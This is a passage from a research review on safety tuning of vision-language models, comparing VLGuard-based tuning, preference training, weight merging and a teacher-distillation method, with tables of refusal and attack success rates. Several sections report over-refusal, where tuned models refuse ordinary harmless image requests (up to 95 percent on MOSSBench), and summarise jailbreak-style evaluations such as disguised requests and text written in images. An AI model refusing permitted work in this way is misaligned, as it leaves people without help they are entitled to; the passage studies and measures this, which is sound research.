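Zong and colleagues built the VLGuard training set to teach vision-language models to refuse harmful requests involving images. It has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, and roughly 3,000 question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4V. Each harmless image comes with one request the model should answer and one it should refuse.

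In post-hoc tuning, a finished vision-language model was trained further on the VLGuard dataset and 5,000 ordinary examples. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, this took less than an hour on two graphics processors. In mixed tuning, VLGuard was added to the original instruction data, where it made up only 0.3 percent of the examples.

The table compares the repaired models with the chat models they came from. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

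| Model | Disguised harmful text answered | XSTest unsafe questions answered | XSTest safe questions refused | Harmful requests written in an image answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna 7B** | 69.4 | 9.5 | 26.0 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78.3 | 26.5 | 8.8 | 90.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, post-hoc tuning | 13.1 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, mixed tuning | 10.6 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| **Llama 2 Chat 7B** | 7.5 | 3.0 | 31.6 | – |
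| MiniGPT-v2 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed tuning | 5.1 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 0 |

After the repair, LLaVA-1.5 refused harmful text more reliably than Vicuna did before any image training, and it refused fewer safe questions. MiniGPT-v2 refused harmful text about as reliably as Llama 2 Chat and refused half as many safe questions. Freezing would have preserved the original models' scores, so on these tests, training and repairing the backbone worked at least as well as freezing it, even for text.

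A builder can combine the two approaches by giving the chat model extra safety training and then freezing it. The training would improve on Vicuna's text refusal, and freezing would preserve the result exactly. This might not help much with images, since text-only safety data barely improved LLaVA-1.5's refusal of most image requests.

The repair also extended beyond its training data. When Zong and colleagues trained on 500 VLGuard images with no privacy examples, the model still declined every privacy-related image in the test. Its perfect score on requests written in an image is harder to interpret, because a model that refused any picture of typed text would score the same, and Zong and colleagues do not report results for harmless requests in that layout.

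#### Why the same data caused far more over-refusal elsewhere

Lee and colleagues also used VLGuard, with Llama 2 Chat as the backbone, and had less success. Mixed tuning reduced the attack success rate on images from 96.2 to 3.1 percent but left it at 44.8 percent on text. When they trained on VLGuard afterwards instead, both rates fell to 0.7 percent, but the model refused 73.2 percent of safe XSTest questions.

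The difference in over-refusal probably comes from the ordinary examples. Lee and colleagues describe the later training stage as using VLGuard alone. When Zong and colleagues also trained on VLGuard alone, LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate on safe questions rose from 8.8 to 58.4 percent. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples brought the rate down to 19.2 percent. Text-only examples from Alpaca worked as well as LLaVA's own image data, so the training data seems to need examples of ordinary requests being answered, with or without images.

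The weaker text result with mixed tuning may be due to a harder test. Lee and colleagues used WildJailbreak, which includes many kinds of tricks, and the mixed model answered 48.6 percent of the requests in it. The other study disguised requests only by adding a sentence that told the model how to begin its answer.

Training on VLGuard alone also lowered the average score on three visual tests from 64.3 to 42.3. Almost all of the drop comes from MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2 to 2.0 percent. The other two scores fell by only 5.2 and 2.8 points. Each MME question has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50 percent, and the model must have been refusing or answering in the wrong form. Most of the drop is therefore a failure to answer, plausibly caused by over-refusal, rather than the model forgetting what it had learned about images, as Lee and colleagues suggest.

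#### Over-refusal in newer models

Safety tuning can make current models refuse far more harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a result from *SafeGRPO* by Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), who tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on the safety dataset VLGuard. The model's refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless image requests that models tend to misjudge, rose from 21.0 to 95.0 percent. Tuning on Think-in-Safety, a safety dataset that includes written reasoning, raised it to 64.0 percent.

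A model that refuses 95 percent of such requests is nearly useless for them, so the low over-refusal that Zong and colleagues found does not always carry over. The training recipe may matter as much as the model. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday conversations, tunes the same Qwen model with three passes over the full VLGuard set, apparently without any ordinary examples. If Rong and colleagues also left out ordinary examples, that could explain much of the increase. VLGuard's answers also contain no reasoning, so training on them may make a reasoning model less likely to work out that a request is harmless.

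*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* kept over-refusal much lower with a balanced training mixture. It trained the language model in Qwen3-VL-8B and froze the vision encoder and projector, the reverse of a frozen-backbone design. Each mixture had at most 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests, and about 1,500 examples of locating objects. For the harmless requests, it used the model's own correct answers as targets, much as Li and colleagues did for their input vectors.

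Refusal of directly harmful requests rose from 78.0 to 92.9 percent when the answer was in words and from 9.7 to 96.5 percent when it was a location. Refusal of harmless MOSSBench requests also rose, from 15.3 to 24.7 percent. Accuracy at pointing to objects barely changed, from 65.5 to 65.4 percent.

The harmless examples had to match the form of the requests. When the researchers removed all safety-related examples that asked for an answer in words, the model still refused harmful questions, but its over-refusal rate on MOSSBench reached 55.0 percent. When they instead removed the harmless examples written to resemble harmful ones, the model refused every harmless request to locate a person in their stereotype test.

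#### Preference training and weight merging

Preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to each request and makes the better one more probable. Lee and colleagues applied it to a vision-language model based on Tulu 2, a relative of Llama 2 that had no preference training. With text-only safety preferences, the attack success rate fell from 64.7 to 40.9 percent on text but only from 95.4 to 90.8 percent on images. With preferences about image requests, it fell to 19.5 percent on text and 14.0 percent on images, but over-refusal rose from 14.4 to 42.0 percent and the visual score fell from 65.3 to 61.3.

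Lee and colleagues recommend weight merging, which needs no further training. They took 40 percent of each weight from the model tuned on VLGuard and 60 percent from a version trained on more image conversations. With Llama 2 Chat, the merged model had attack success rates below 1 percent on both text and images and a visual score of 61.6, not far below the 64.3 of the ordinary image-trained model. With Vicuna, the merged model's over-refusal rate was 31.1 percent, down from 92.8 percent for the VLGuard-tuned model, but its visual score was only 49.4, against 61.1 before any safety tuning. They chose the 40 percent share by comparing results on the same safety and visual tests, so the reported results may overstate how well the method works. The merged weights differ from those of the original chat model, so its text behaviour may not be preserved.

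### Restoring text ability is a different repair

Builders can also protect or restore the language skills that image training damages. NVIDIA's NVLM team mixed good text data into its image training and raised the average text score from 79.8 to 84.1. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) instead used the original language model as a teacher.

The student is nanoVLM, a vision-language model with only 460 million parameters, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the chat model inside it. A text-only teacher can't normally evaluate answers about an image, so the researchers give it access to the student's keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to find and retrieve information. At each layer, the student computes these vectors for the image and the text, and the teacher applies its own queries to them. This lets the teacher's predictions take the image into account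 without any new weights.

The student then learns from both the teacher and the training answers:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{answers}}$$

$\alpha$ is 0.7 for eight datasets that depend heavily on language and reasoning. It is zero for nine datasets of documents, charts and other text in images, because the teacher was never trained to read images. After training, the developer discards the teacher, so the finished model is no larger or slower than before.

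The table shows average scores from 0 to 1. The middle row is a control that had the same further image training without the teacher.

| Model | Text-only tests | Documents and reading |
|---|---|---|
| nanoVLM at the start | 0.444 | 0.629 |
| After more image training | 0.382 | 0.592 |
| After more image training with the teacher | 0.444 | 0.557 |

The teacher prevented the loss on text-only tests, but the model read documents less well. Irawan and colleagues found that the model sometimes corrected words or rounded numbers instead of copying them. For example, it read the nonsense string "PEAEC" as "peace". Using the teacher on all the data was far worse, with a document score of 0.461.

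The experiment started from a vision-language model, so a version that matches its text score may still score lower on text than the original chat model did before its first image training. The experiment also used one very small model family and trained each version once.

Neither study tested refusal, and text scores don't reliably show whether a model has kept it. Lee and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat averaged 51.4 percent on seven text tests both before and after image training, even though that training removed much of its refusal.

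The teacher method could be adapted to restore refusal. A builder could add harmful text requests to the training data and train the student to match the original chat model's replies, so that the student learns both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones. The original model would be a less reliable teacher for harmful images, because it would receive them as the student's image states, and frozen chat models often fail to refuse harmful content in that form.
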